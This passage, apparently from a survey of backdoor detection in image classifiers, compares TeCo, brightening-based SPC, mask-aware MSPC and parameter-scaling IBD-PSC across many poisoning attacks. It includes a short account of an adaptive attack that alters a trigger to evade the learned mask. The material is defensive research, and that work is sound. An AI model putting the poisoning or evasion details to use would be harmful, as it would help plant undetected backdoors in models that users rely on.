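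TeCo's worst result was against BadNets, the simplest attack, on CIFAR-10 with MobileViT. At the threshold with the best F1, it flagged 44% of clean images and missed 10% of triggered ones. With PreActResNet18 on the same dataset, the AUROC for BadNets was 0.911, so the result depends on the network as well as the trigger. Guan, Liang and He (2024) found an even larger effect in *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing*, with an AUROC of about 0.5 on VGG models. The attack's implementation and training can also affect the result. Hou and colleagues measured 0.675 for Blend on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, while Liu and colleagues had reported 0.935 with PreActResNet18.

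Liu and colleagues also trained 30 models on GTSRB, using three attacks and ten target labels, and TeCo's AUROC was never below 0.874. On ImageNet200, TeCo detected BadNets patches covering 0.1% of the image slightly better than patches covering 0.9% (0.996 against 0.978). Its performance dropped most when every class was under attack and the trigger shifted each image to a different label, for example from class 4 to class 7. Its average AUROC on GTSRB then fell to 0.775, just below the frequency detector's 0.791.

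All of these models give one label per image. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) found an adapted version of TeCo ineffective for semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel.

### Choosing a threshold without clean images

TeCo needs no clean images to compute a score, but the defender still has to choose the score above which an input counts as suspicious. Liu and colleagues suggest a threshold of 1 for defenders who have no data to set one. This threshold classified about 79% of inputs correctly on test sets that were roughly half clean and half triggered, where guessing would get 50%.

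Accuracy differed widely between datasets. For convolutional networks, it was 92.4% on GTSRB but only 65.0% on Tiny ImageNet. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised accuracy on Tiny ImageNet to 79.3%. A lower threshold cannot reduce false alarms, so the improvement must come from detecting triggered images with scores between 0.5 and 1, which made up more than a quarter of the triggered images. On CIFAR-10, the same change reduced accuracy from 85.2% to 78.2% because it flagged more clean images. No single threshold suits both datasets, and a defender without labelled examples cannot tell which threshold to use.

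If the defender has a few clean images, Liu and colleagues recommend using the average score of those images as the threshold. With 50 images, this gave an accuracy of 90.5% for convolutional networks and 88.9% for transformers. These results are surprisingly good. If clean scores are spread evenly around their average, about half of clean images exceed the threshold, which limits accuracy to about 75% on a balanced test set. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network came close to that limit, at 80.8%.

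On Tiny ImageNet, however, the rule reached 96.2% whether it used 1, 10 or 50 clean images. That would make sense if nearly all the clean images had the same score. The models labelled only about 56% of clean images correctly even without corruption, so perhaps almost any corruption changed their labels at the mildest severity. In that case, the clean images had consistent scores only because their labels all changed so easily, and the rule may work less well on a more robust classifier.

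A defender who has seen one attack could also tune the threshold on it. Liu and colleagues tuned the threshold on BadNets with CIFAR-10 and applied it to the six other attacks. Accuracy averaged 89.7%, with a false positive rate of 15.1%, which is too high for a service where nearly all inputs are harmless.

TeCo raises many more false alarms if the model has no backdoor. Using thresholds from backdoored models, it flagged about 55% of clean images on an ordinary GTSRB classifier. Clean images therefore had more uneven robustness on the ordinary model than on the backdoored ones, so the evenness that TeCo relies on depends partly on the model. Liu and colleagues suggest first using a separate detector to check whether the model has a backdoor. They also propose using the false alarms as a test, because a model may be free of a backdoor if TeCo flags a large share of a batch of known clean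 images. Without such a check, a defender should not use TeCo as a precaution on a model they know nothing about.

### Up to 75 extra queries

In the worst case, the defender submits 75 corrupted copies (15 corruptions at five severities) as well as the original, while SCALE-UP needs five copies. Stopping as soon as the label changes reduces the number to 45 for the typical clean image in the earlier example and 51 for the typical triggered one. But the defender then has to wait for each answer before sending the next severity, which is slower than sending all the copies in one batch. The defender also has to produce the corrupted images. Liu and colleagues name this overhead as TeCo's main limitation and hope to replace the 15 corruptions with a single well-designed one. Their results suggest this will be hard, since no group of corruptions scored above 0.780 alone.

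Using fewer severities is a more promising way to save queries. Liu and colleagues repeated their tests with the maximum severity set to each value from 1 to 5. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the average AUROC barely changed, so 15 copies worked about as well as 75. Detection suffered more on CIFAR-100, where the AUROC averaged 0.884 over the five settings, compared with 0.920 with all five severities.

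With only one severity, every recorded number is either 1 (the label changed) or 2 (it did not). The typical triggered image scores 0.49 and the typical clean image scores 0, so the ranking is still correct. But the highest possible score is just under 0.5, so a defender who kept the suggested threshold of 1 would flag nothing.

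## Early 2024: where brightening fails, and a mask that repairs part of it

TeCo replaced brightening with 15 kinds of corruption. In March 2024, Pal and colleagues kept brightening and examined the individual images on which the brightening test gives the wrong answer. They used the test to find triggered images in a training set instead of checking inputs at run time. A defender trains a model on the suspect data, so that the model learns any backdoor there, and then measures the scaled prediction consistency (SPC) of each training image.

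### How clipping erases a trigger

Clipping can make a bright trigger disappear. Suppose the trigger is a white patch on a grey background with a value of 0.3.

| Factor | Background | Patch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Brightening the image by a factor of 5 leaves the patch white but turns everything around it white too, so the model can no longer distinguish the trigger it associates with the target label. Pal and colleagues found some triggers that merged with the background in this way and others whose own pattern vanished. Hou and colleagues independently described the same problem, using a white square as their example.

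Brightening can also erase faint overlays. In Pal and colleagues' version of Blend, a triggered image is 80% original picture and 20% random pattern, so the pattern can change a pixel by at most 0.2. A mid-grey pixel of 0.5 ends up between 0.4 and 0.6, and multiplying any value in that range by 3 makes the pixel white. The pattern survives larger factors in dark areas, but in one of their CIFAR-10 examples it had almost vanished at a factor of 7.

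SPC could not separate clean from triggered images under Blend. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.503, and a threshold of 0.5 flagged 18.3% of the clean images but only 12.7% of the triggered ones. Under BadNets, its AUROC was 0.832, below the 0.971 that Guo and colleagues had reported, and the scores of both clean and triggered images varied widely. The same threshold caught 56.9% of the triggered images on average, but this rate varied greatly across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 29.6 percentage points.

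### Clean images that keep their label

Pal and colleagues also looked at clean images with high SPC, most of which showed a dark object. If an object has a pixel value of 0.02 and its background 0.4, scaling by a factor of 11 raises these values to 0.22 and 1. The object is still dark, its outline is intact, and it stands out more than before, so the model is likely to keep its label.

Less often, the whole picture washed out and the label still stayed the same. A classifier must label even a blank white image. If that label is "airplane", a photograph of an airplane can turn completely white and its prediction will still count as perfectly stable. This may partly explain why Guo and colleagues found that clean images from some classes score much higher than those from others.

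In one case, brightening removed every visible feature of a cat from a picture, but a yellow patch remained and the model still predicted "cat". Pal and colleagues cut out the patch and pasted it onto other images. The model again predicted "cat" for a black image and for a dark, noisy one, though neither showed a cat. The patch did not change the predicted label of another CIFAR-10 photograph. The model had apparently learned a weak association between the patch and cats by accident, and brightening exposed it by removing everything else.

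Guo and colleagues' per-class correction can help with classes that are stable as a whole, but it cannot restore a trigger that clipping has erased. It also does little about a single dark or oddly coloured image in an otherwise unstable class.

### Brightening only the part that matters

The repair removes most of the picture before brightening it. If the defender knew where the trigger was, they could black out everything else, so the background could no longer turn white around it. A clean image masked the same way would lose its main object, so its predicted label should change.

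Pal and colleagues call this mask-aware SPC, or MSPC. For a training image $x_i$, the score is

$$\ell_{\text{MSPC}}(x_i,m,\tau)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{n\in\mathcal{S}}\phi\big(C(x_i)-C(n\cdot x_i^m)\big),\qquad x_i^m=(x_i-\tau)\odot m.$$

- $C(x)$ is the number of the label that the model gives image $x$.
- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of multipliers, here the whole numbers from 2 to 12, and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is how many there are.
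- $\tau$ is a small amount, 0.1 in the experiments, that the defender subtracts from every pixel.
- $m$ is the mask, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The same mask applies to every image, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.
- $\phi(z)$ is 1 if $z=0$, meaning that the two labels match, and −1 otherwise.

The score runs from −1, if none of the masked and brightened copies keeps the original label, to 1, if all of them do. A high score marks an image as suspicious, even though Pal and colleagues call it a loss.

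In the earlier example, a mask of 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere makes the background black at every factor. The patch has a value of 0.9 after the subtraction and is white again from a factor of 2 up. It therefore stays visible, whereas ordinary brightening had erased it by a factor of 5.

Subtracting $\tau$ is meant to keep the trigger's darker pixels from reaching the maximum too soon, so it does little for such a bright patch. A pixel of 0.15, for example, would become white at a factor of 7, but after the subtraction it reaches only 0.6 at a factor of 12. The exact value of $\tau$ does not seem to matter much, since the AUROC on CIFAR-10 stayed above 0.9 for most values Pal and colleagues tried.

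### Learning the mask while sorting the images

The defender knows neither where the trigger is nor which images contain it. Comparing triggered images would make the trigger easier to find. Pal and colleagues alternate between the two problems, using each answer to improve the other.

Let $w_i$ be 1 if the defender currently believes that image $i$ is triggered and 0 if not. The upper level of the optimisation sorts the $N$ training images:

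$$\min_{w\in\{0,1\}^N}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-w_i)\,\ell_{\text{MSPC}}(x_i,m^*(w),\tau).$$

The sum covers only the images sorted as clean, because $1-w_i$ is 0 for the rest. With the mask held fixed, the sum is lowest when every image with a positive score goes into the triggered pile and every image with a negative score goes into the clean one. For example, if three images score 0.8, −0.6 and −1, putting only the first in the triggered pile gives the lowest sum, −1.6.

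The lower level finds the best mask $m^*(w)$ for the current triggered pile:

$$m^*(w)=\arg\min_{m}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{n\in\mathcal{S}}D_{KL}\big(f(x_i)\,\|\,f(n\cdot x_i^m)\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's full list of confidences, and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another. The divergence replaces the count of matching labels because labels change in jumps, which gives gradient descent no direction to follow. The last term, the sum of the mask's values multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, favours small masks. The resulting mask keeps as little of the picture as possible while preserving the model's predictions on suspected images.

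The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Train a model on the suspect dataset.
2. Set every value in the mask to 1, which keeps the whole picture.
3. Score every training image and sort the images by whether the score is positive or negative.
4. Adjust the mask by gradient descent, using only the images in the triggered pile.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 (four rounds in the experiments), then score the images a final time and flag those with positive scores.

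The sorting step ignores that changing $w$ also changes the best mask. Pal and colleagues accept this shortcut because it makes the problem much easier to solve and worked well in their tests.

The first sorting can be very poor. The mask is still 1 everywhere, so the sorting is close to ordinary SPC, which flagged 12.7% of triggered and 18.3% of clean images under Blend. At those rates, the triggered pile for a CIFAR-10 training set with 5,000 triggered images out of 50,000 would contain about 635 triggered and 8,200 clean images. The method still caught 99.9% of the triggered images in the end. A likely reason is that all images share one mask. The triggered images contain the same pattern, so a single mask can preserve the model's prediction on all of them, while the clean images have little in common for a mask to keep.

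The defender needs only the suspect dataset and a model trained on it, and no clean images. Most methods for cleaning training sets need more than this. *SCR* (2026), for instance, calibrates its threshold on trusted clean images. Here the threshold is always 0. With 11 multipliers, an image scores above 0 if at least six copies keep their label. This is the same majority vote as a threshold of 0.5 on ordinary SPC, so the improvement must come from the altered copies.

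### Results by attack

Pal and colleagues used ResNet-18 without data augmentation and tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Three are new to this report. Trojan uses a trigger reconstructed from the network's last layer. DFST restyles the whole picture, here to look like a sunrise. Adaptive-Blend uses half of an overlay in training and all of it in the attack. It also leaves half of the altered training images with their true labels. Adaptive-Blend poisoned 0.3% of the data, while the other attacks poisoned 10%.

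The table gives AUROCs, then the shares of triggered and clean images that MSPC flagged at its threshold of 0. STRIP had access to 100 clean images.

| Dataset | Attack | SPC | STRIP | MSPC | Triggered flagged | Clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 0.832 | 1.000 | 0.951 | 100% | 15.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | 0.503 | 0.996 | 0.953 | 99.9% | 10.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Label-Consistent | 0.925 | 0.989 | 0.954 | 99.6% | 14.3% |
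| CIFAR-10 | TUAP | 0.813 | 0.986 | 0.928 | 99.0% | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Trojan | 0.769 | 0.995 | 0.955 | 100% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 0.726 | 0.896 | 0.933 | 87.9% | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | DFST | 0.352 | 0.768 | 0.575 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive-Blend | 0.331 | 0.138 | 0.905 | 90.4% | 12.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | BadNets | 0.979 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 100% | 0.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Blend | 0.712 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 97.9% | 0.6% |
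| Tiny ImageNet | WaNet | 0.991 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 100% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet200 | BadNets | 0.966 | 0.868 | 0.998 | 100% | 0.6% |
| ImageNet200 | Blend | 0.632 | 0.992 | 0.984 | 93.5% | 0.3% |

The mask improved on ordinary SPC in every row, most of all for the overlays that clipping erases. It also helped with WaNet, which has no patch to isolate. Pal and colleagues suggest that for such triggers, the mask keeps the part that most affects the model.

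STRIP still did better than MSPC on six of the eight CIFAR-10 attacks. MSPC has the higher average there (0.894 against 0.846) only because STRIP failed on Adaptive-Blend. Even on that attack, at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, a defender using MSPC would catch about 136 of the 150 poisoned images but discard nearly 6,000 clean ones.

The method's clear failure was on DFST, where its AUROC averaged 0.575, with a standard deviation of 0.175 over three runs. Two other methods that need no clean images scored 0.848 and 0.886. DFST changes the style of a picture, which alters its colours everywhere, so there may be no small region for a mask to keep. Pal and colleagues name this as a possible limitation and leave such attacks to future work.

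### One class in ten

The false positive rates are close to the fraction of images in a single class. They are a little over 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and about 0.5% on the two datasets with 200 classes. This would happen if the model gave nearly all masked clean images the same label, because clean images that already had that label would keep it and look triggered. If one class in ten tied with the triggered images and the other nine scored lower, the AUROC would be 0.95, which is almost exactly the result for four of the CIFAR-10 attacks.

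The accuracy of retrained models supports the same conclusion. Pal and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained on the rest. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 88.3% to 79.3% under Blend, from 88.6% to 79.6% under Trojan and from 88.2% to 79.4% under WaNet. A model would lose about the same nine points if it could no longer recognise one of the ten classes. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet200, where one class hardly affects the total, accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly.

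The false alarms most likely come from the target class, since Hou and colleagues found that SCALE-UP raised far more false alarms on that class's clean images than on others. If so, the low attack success rates after retraining (0.5% for BadNets and 0% for Trojan) are less impressive than they look, because a model with no training images labelled "deer" will never predict "deer". A breakdown of the false alarms by class would show whether this is the case.

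Retraining also failed to remove some backdoors. On ImageNet200, MSPC caught 93.5% of the Blend images, but the attack still succeeded 89.3% of the time after retraining. The images it missed, about 0.65% of the original dataset, were enough to teach the model the trigger again. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, the average success rate after retraining was 32.9%, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. These figures fit a backdoor that survived almost intact in one of the three runs and disappeared in the other two, and a defender who cleans a dataset once would not know which outcome they got.

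### Tests by others, and an attack on the mask

Hou and colleagues ran MSPC's published code on CIFAR-10 and got AUROCs of 0.980 for BadNets and 0.986 for BATT, the rotation attack. For WaNet, they got only 0.747, and the method caught 55.1% of the triggered images. They suspect that their WaNet result differs from Pal and colleagues' because they used WaNet's "noise mode" and Pal and colleagues did not. In this mode, the attacker also trains on images with random warps and correct labels, so that the model learns to respond only to the trigger's exact warp.

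*RPP* reports results for ten attacks on CIFAR-10. With equal class sizes, MSPC caught 86% of triggered images on average and flagged 19% of clean ones. When one class had 100 times as many images as each of the others, the share caught fell to 31%, and at 200 times it fell to 17%. *RPP* attributes the drop to how MSPC optimises a cross-entropy loss, but MSPC has no such loss. Another possible cause is that the first triggered pile contains too few triggered images for the mask to pick out what they share.

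Pal and colleagues also tested their method against an attacker who knows the learned mask. Starting from a backdoored model, they changed a BadNets-like trigger so that the model's predictions on masked, brightened copies differed as much as possible from its original prediction. The average score of triggered images fell from 0.991 to −0.725, slightly below the −0.684 of clean images, and the attack still succeeded every time.

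They then put the new trigger into 10% of a training set, trained a fresh model and reran the whole method. The AUROC returned to 0.955. They suggest that several different masks may work, or that the trigger's ability to evade detection does not carry over to a new model. They report a standard deviation of 0.333 for the three runs, which must be a mistake. AUROCs cannot exceed 1, so three that average 0.955 have a standard deviation of at most about 0.08.

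This is reassuring for cleaning a dataset, where the attacker has to choose the trigger before the defender trains the model and learns the mask. But the test covers only one kind of trigger, and the attacker did not try to make that trigger work across several models.

### What run-time use would require

MSPC cleans a training set, so it offers no protection against a backdoor that an attacker put directly into the model's parameters. It also learns its mask from thousands of images together, so to judge a single input, the defender would have to learn the mask beforehand and keep it fixed. Checking an input would then take only 12 queries, one for the original image and 11 for the masked copies, and would need only the predicted labels.

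Learning the mask is harder because it requires gradients from the model and a collection that includes enough triggered images. A company that trained its own model has both, but a customer of a prediction service has neither. The customer could save incoming images until enough of them are triggered, but would still need access to the model's parameters to learn a mask.

The method would also need testing on new images, because all of these results are for images the model was trained on. A fixed mask would give the attacker back the advantage that retraining removed. In the adaptive test, the altered trigger scored as clean and still worked every time as long as the model and the mask stayed the same, as they would at run time. A defender would at least have to keep the mask secret, and perhaps replace it regularly.

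A mask also leaves the limit on pixel values in place and only reduces the damage the limit causes. Hou and colleagues avoided the limit by enlarging the model's parameters, which have no maximum.

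## Mid-2024: enlarging the model's parameters instead (IBD-PSC)

Hou and colleagues multiply the parameters of the model's batch normalisation layers, which most convolutional networks have after each convolution. They leave the picture unchanged, so clipping cannot erase a trigger however large the multiplier is.

### Batch normalisation

While a network trains, the inputs to each layer keep shifting because the earlier layers are changing. *Batch Normalization* (2015) introduced a layer that holds these inputs in a steady range. With it, a leading ImageNet classifier matched its original performance in 7% of the training steps.

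The layer turns each value $a$ from the convolution into

$$b=\gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of such values, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The fraction rescales the values to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The network then multiplies them by a scale $\gamma$ and adds a shift $\beta$, both of which it learns during training.

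Hou and colleagues multiply $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5, which makes the layer's output exactly 1.5 times as large. ReLU, which usually comes next, sets negative values to 0 and keeps positive ones, so it preserves the enlargement. The next convolution does too, because it only multiplies and adds.

During training, the next batch normalisation layer would cancel the enlargement by dividing by a larger standard deviation. But at run time, the layer uses a mean and standard deviation stored from training, which the enlargement doesn't change. Suppose two such layers each have $\gamma=1$, $\beta=0.5$, a stored mean of 2 and a stored standard deviation of 1, and the convolution between them doubles its input.

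| Stage | Original model | Both layers enlarged |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the first layer | 3 | 3 |
| Leaving the first layer | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| After the convolution | 3 | 4.5 |
| Leaving the second layer | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The two enlargements triple the value. Multiplying by 1.5 twice accounts for a factor of only 2.25, and the rest arises because the second layer subtracts a stored mean that has not been enlarged. Over many layers, a small multiplier can therefore greatly enlarge the features that the network uses for its final decision. Hou and colleagues confirmed this by enlarging the last four and the last eight layers of their models. The final features became larger and more varied each time.

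If all features grew by the same factor, the model would mostly keep its labels and become more confident in them. In practice they grow unevenly, because the stored means do not grow and the shortcuts in a ResNet add values that have passed through fewer enlarged layers. This changes the balance between features, which can change the label. Hou and colleagues also give a theorem on why triggered inputs should keep their labels.

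### Confidence as more layers grow

Their first experiment used ResNet-18, which has 20 batch normalisation layers, on CIFAR-10. They trained models with BadNets, WaNet and BATT backdoors (the BATT trigger was a 16-degree rotation), each with an attack success rate above 99%. They then enlarged the parameters of the last batch normalisation layer, then the last two, and so on. At each step they averaged the confidence in the original label over 2,000 test images.

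Confidence fell for clean images and hardly moved for triggered ones under all three attacks. In a model without a backdoor, it fell at almost the same rate for both, so the stability must come from what the backdoored model learned. Hou and colleagues call this stability parameter-oriented scaling consistency, or PSC. Guo and colleagues had found the same pattern with brightening.

### The algorithm

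The defender prepares the enlarged models once and then uses them for every input:

1. Multiply $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in the last batch normalisation layer by 1.5, and measure the model's error on 100 clean images with known labels.
2. Enlarge the layer before it as well, and continue backwards until the error passes 60%. Call the number of enlarged layers $k$.
3. Build five models, with the last $k$, $k+1$, $k+2$, $k+3$ and $k+4$ layers enlarged.
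4. Give an input to the original model and note its label, $y'$.
5. Give the same input to the five enlarged models, and average their confidence in $y'$.
6. Flag the input if the average is above 0.9.

If $\hat{\mathcal{F}}_i^{\omega}(x)_{y'}$ is the confidence in $y'$ of the model whose last $i$ layers are multiplied by $\omega$, and $n$ is the number of enlarged models, the score is

$$PSC(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=k}^{k+n-1}\hat{\mathcal{F}}_i^{\omega}(x)_{y'}.$$

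The formula in the paper starts the sum at $i=1$, which must be a slip, because the paper's description of the five models makes clear that the sum should start at $k$. On one backdoored model, the search stopped at $k=10$. With $n=5$, the printed formula would add 14 confidences and divide by 5, so the "average" could reach 2.8.

The following example uses $k=10$ and invented confidences. The original model labels the clean input "frog" and the triggered one "deer".

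| Layers enlarged | Clean input: confidence in "frog" | Triggered input: confidence in "deer" |
|---|---|---|
| Last 10 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Last 11 | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| Last 12 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Last 13 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Last 14 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Average (PSC) | 0.27 | 0.97 |

Only the triggered input has an average above 0.9. The threshold is strict because a single model can bring the average below it. If four models give a confidence of 1 and the fifth gives 0.4, the average is 0.88, and the defender would let that input through.

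The 60% rule adapts the test to the model. It enlarges more layers in a network that tolerates enlargement well, so that the first enlarged model gets most clean images wrong. The printed algorithm does not cover a model whose error never passes 60%. In that case, the search would end with every layer enlarged, leaving no more layers to enlarge for the other four models.

The exact settings matter little on the three attacks Hou and colleagues used to study them (BadNets, WaNet and BATT on CIFAR-10). Detection improved as the multiplier rose from 1 and levelled off at about 1.5. Thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 gave high F1 scores. Adding enlarged models improved detection of WaNet and BATT until there were five. The error limit made little difference except for BATT, which they detected best with a limit of around 60%. These three attacks also appear in the main results, so the settings may suit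 them slightly too well, but Hou and colleagues kept the same settings for every other attack and dataset.

### Results on 13 attacks

The main tests used ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 10%, and almost every attack succeeded more than 96% of the time. The ImageNet subset has 200 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: AUROC | F1 | GTSRB: AUROC | F1 | ImageNet subset: AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
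| BadNets | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.968 | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Blend | 0.998 | 0.960 | 0.953 | 0.928 | 0.989 | 0.833 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| IAD | 0.983 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| WaNet | 0.984 | 0.956 | 0.986 | 0.973 | 0.967 | 0.981 |
| ISSBA | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| BATT | 0.999 | 0.966 | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

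Hou and colleagues report average AUROCs for IBD-PSC of 0.992 on CIFAR-10, 0.969 on GTSRB and 0.990 on the ImageNet subset. These are right or nearly right, since the individual scores average 0.991, 0.965 and 0.990. But they report an average of 0.731 for SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10, while its seven scores average 0.874. IBD-PSC's lead on CIFAR-10 is therefore about half the gap between the printed averages.

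No attack defeats the detector, which is the main strength of these results. Blend, which clipping hides from SCALE-UP, is among the easiest attacks to detect on CIFAR-10. Blend also has the lowest F1 in the table, 0.833 on the ImageNet subset, even though the AUROC there is 0.989. The detector ranks the images well, but 0.9 is a poor threshold for this case. If nearly all of its alarms were correct, it missed more than a quarter of the triggered images.

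On CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues also tested six other attacks, with an average AUROC of 0.978:

- Adap-Patch, the patch counterpart of Adaptive-Blend: 0.999
- BPP, whose trigger is a reduction in the number of colour levels: 0.990
- TaCT: 0.986
- Label-Consistent: 0.980
- SRA: 0.976
- Narcissus: 0.939

The SRA result shows that IBD-PSC, unlike Pal and colleagues' mask, can detect a backdoor planted without poisoning the training data. Narcissus was the hardest attack to detect, and *RPP* later measured a false positive rate of 24.7% against it.

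Performance was similar on two other convolutional networks, PreActResNet18 and MobileNet. The lowest AUROC was 0.937, for WaNet on CIFAR-10 with MobileNet. Changing the target label to each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes also made little difference.

### Which layers to enlarge

Hou and colleagues enlarge many layers slightly because enlarging one layer a lot gave erratic results. They multiplied a single layer's parameters and measured the share of clean CIFAR-10 images that the model then gave the target label. A high share means the enlargement has overridden the images' content.

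| Layer | Multiplier | BadNets | WaNet | BATT | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 96.8% | 10.5% | 62.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 92.4% | 93.3% | 5.0% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.2% |
| 15 | 5 | 11.4% | 99.3% | 99.1% | 76.8% |
| 15 | 100,000 | 29.0% | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |

A multiplier of 5 on layer 1 works for BadNets and fails for WaNet, while on layer 15 the reverse is true. For some combinations of layer and attack, no multiplier works. A defender does not know which attack they face, so they cannot choose the right layer in advance.

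The starting layer also matters. Hou and colleagues start from the last layer because earlier studies had found that elaborate triggers show up mainly in a network's deeper layers. They compared this choice with starting from the first layer and with enlarging all the layers. The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | From the last layer | From the first layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
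| BadNets | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.961 |
| Blend | 0.998 | 0.678 | 0.664 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.972 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| IAD | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.949 |
| WaNet | 0.984 | 0.910 | 0.938 |
| ISSBA | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.949 |
| BATT | 0.999 | 0.635 | 0.947 |
| SRA | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Label-Consistent | 0.980 | 0.450 | 0.224 |
| Narcissus | 0.939 | 0.941 | 0.992 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.679 |

Starting from the first layer fails for Blend, BATT and Label-Consistent. Hou and colleagues suggest that early layers represent these triggers much like ordinary image content, so enlarging those layers disturbs both. Enlarging all layers works even worse for Label-Consistent, with an AUROC of 0.224. This means the model's confidence usually falls faster on triggered images than on clean ones, while the detector assumes the opposite.

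Hou and colleagues name WaNet as one of the three failures when all layers are enlarged, but its AUROC there is 0.938. Their results show that the third failure is Adap-Patch. Narcissus is an exception to the general pattern, because enlarging all layers raised its AUROC from 0.939 to 0.992. Enlarging only the last layers is therefore the safest choice for an unknown attack, though not the best for every attack.

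Shrinking the parameters does not work. With multipliers from 0.1 to 0.9, the AUROC fell for BadNets, WaNet and BATT, and F1 came close to 0. The low F1 alone would be weak evidence, because shrinking could lower every confidence below the 0.9 threshold without changing the ranking, but the lower AUROCs show that the ranking also got worse. Disturbing the parameters is therefore not enough, and the detector seems to depend on enlarging the features.

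### False alarms

A defender who downloads a model usually does not know whether it has a backdoor, so the detector must also flag few clean images when the model has none. Hou and colleagues trained five backdoor-free models on each dataset. IBD-PSC flagged 2.1–3.0% of clean images on CIFAR-10, 6.1–7.0% on GTSRB and 0.3–0.4% on the ImageNet subset. TeCo had flagged about 55% on an ordinary GTSRB classifier.

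They attribute the higher rate on GTSRB to overfitting, as Guo and colleagues did for SCALE-UP. They expect real datasets to resemble ImageNet more than GTSRB, but GTSRB consists of traffic signs, so the higher rate would still matter to anyone building a traffic-sign recognizer.

Clean images from the target class are a harder test because the model already gives them the backdoor's target label. The table shows the share of clean CIFAR-10 images that each detector flagged on backdoored models.

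| Attack | SCALE-UP: target class | SCALE-UP: other classes | IBD-PSC: target class | IBD-PSC: other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.7% | 29.0% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Blend | 54.3% | 19.8% | 18.3% | 2.6% |
| PhysicalBA | 90.6% | 24.0% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| WaNet | 76.7% | 28.1% | 69.2% | 8.2% |
| ISSBA | 93.9% | 20.7% | 17.2% | 0.6% |
| BATT | 57.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% | 6.9% |
| SRA | 65.6% | 29.3% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
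| Adap-Patch | 93.8% | 25.8% | 4.3% | 3.0% |

IBD-PSC does better in every comparison. For BadNets, BATT and SRA, it flags the target class less often than the other classes. Hou and colleagues found that the enlarged models tended to give clean target-class images the same wrong label, often a class that is hard to classify, such as "cat". They had not expected this and did not explain it.

The IBD-PSC paper concludes that the detector works whether or not a clean image belongs to the target class. The WaNet result contradicts this, because if the target label were "airplane", the filter would block more than two thirds of clean airplane images.

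The WaNet figures also conflict with the main results. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of test images per class, so the overall false positive rate would be 14.3%. At that rate, a detector that caught every triggered image would have an F1 of only 0.93 on a test set that is half triggered and half clean, but Hou and colleagues report 0.956. The two results probably come from different models or test sets.

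Part of the improvement over SCALE-UP comes from using confidences. When Hou and colleagues counted matching labels instead, the false positive rate rose from 1.9% to 9.8% for BadNets in the non-target classes and from 69.2% to 81.4% for WaNet in the target class.

Under BadNets, IBD-PSC flags about 1.7% of clean images. If one input in a thousand carries a trigger, it raises about 17 false alarms for every triggered input.

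### Cleaning a training set

Hou and colleagues also tested IBD-PSC on Pal and colleagues' task of finding triggered images in training data, using CIFAR-10. It caught all the triggered images under BadNets, WaNet and BATT. Hou and colleagues describe the false positive rate as close to 0%, but they report rates between 6.6% and 8.1%, which means discarding about 3,000 clean images or more.

Retraining without the flagged images reduced the attack success rate to at most 0.9%. Clean accuracy was 89.3% for BadNets, 87.8% for WaNet and 86.0% for BATT, 4 to 8 percentage points lower than in the backdoored models. IBD-PSC removed WaNet more reliably than Pal and colleagues' mask did but, unlike the mask, it needs clean images to choose the layers.

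### Attacks with more than one target

In all of these tests, the trigger leads to a single target label. In an all-to-all attack, like the one that weakened TeCo on GTSRB, the label also depends on the image's own class, so the model has to recognise both the picture and the trigger, and disturbing either can change the label.

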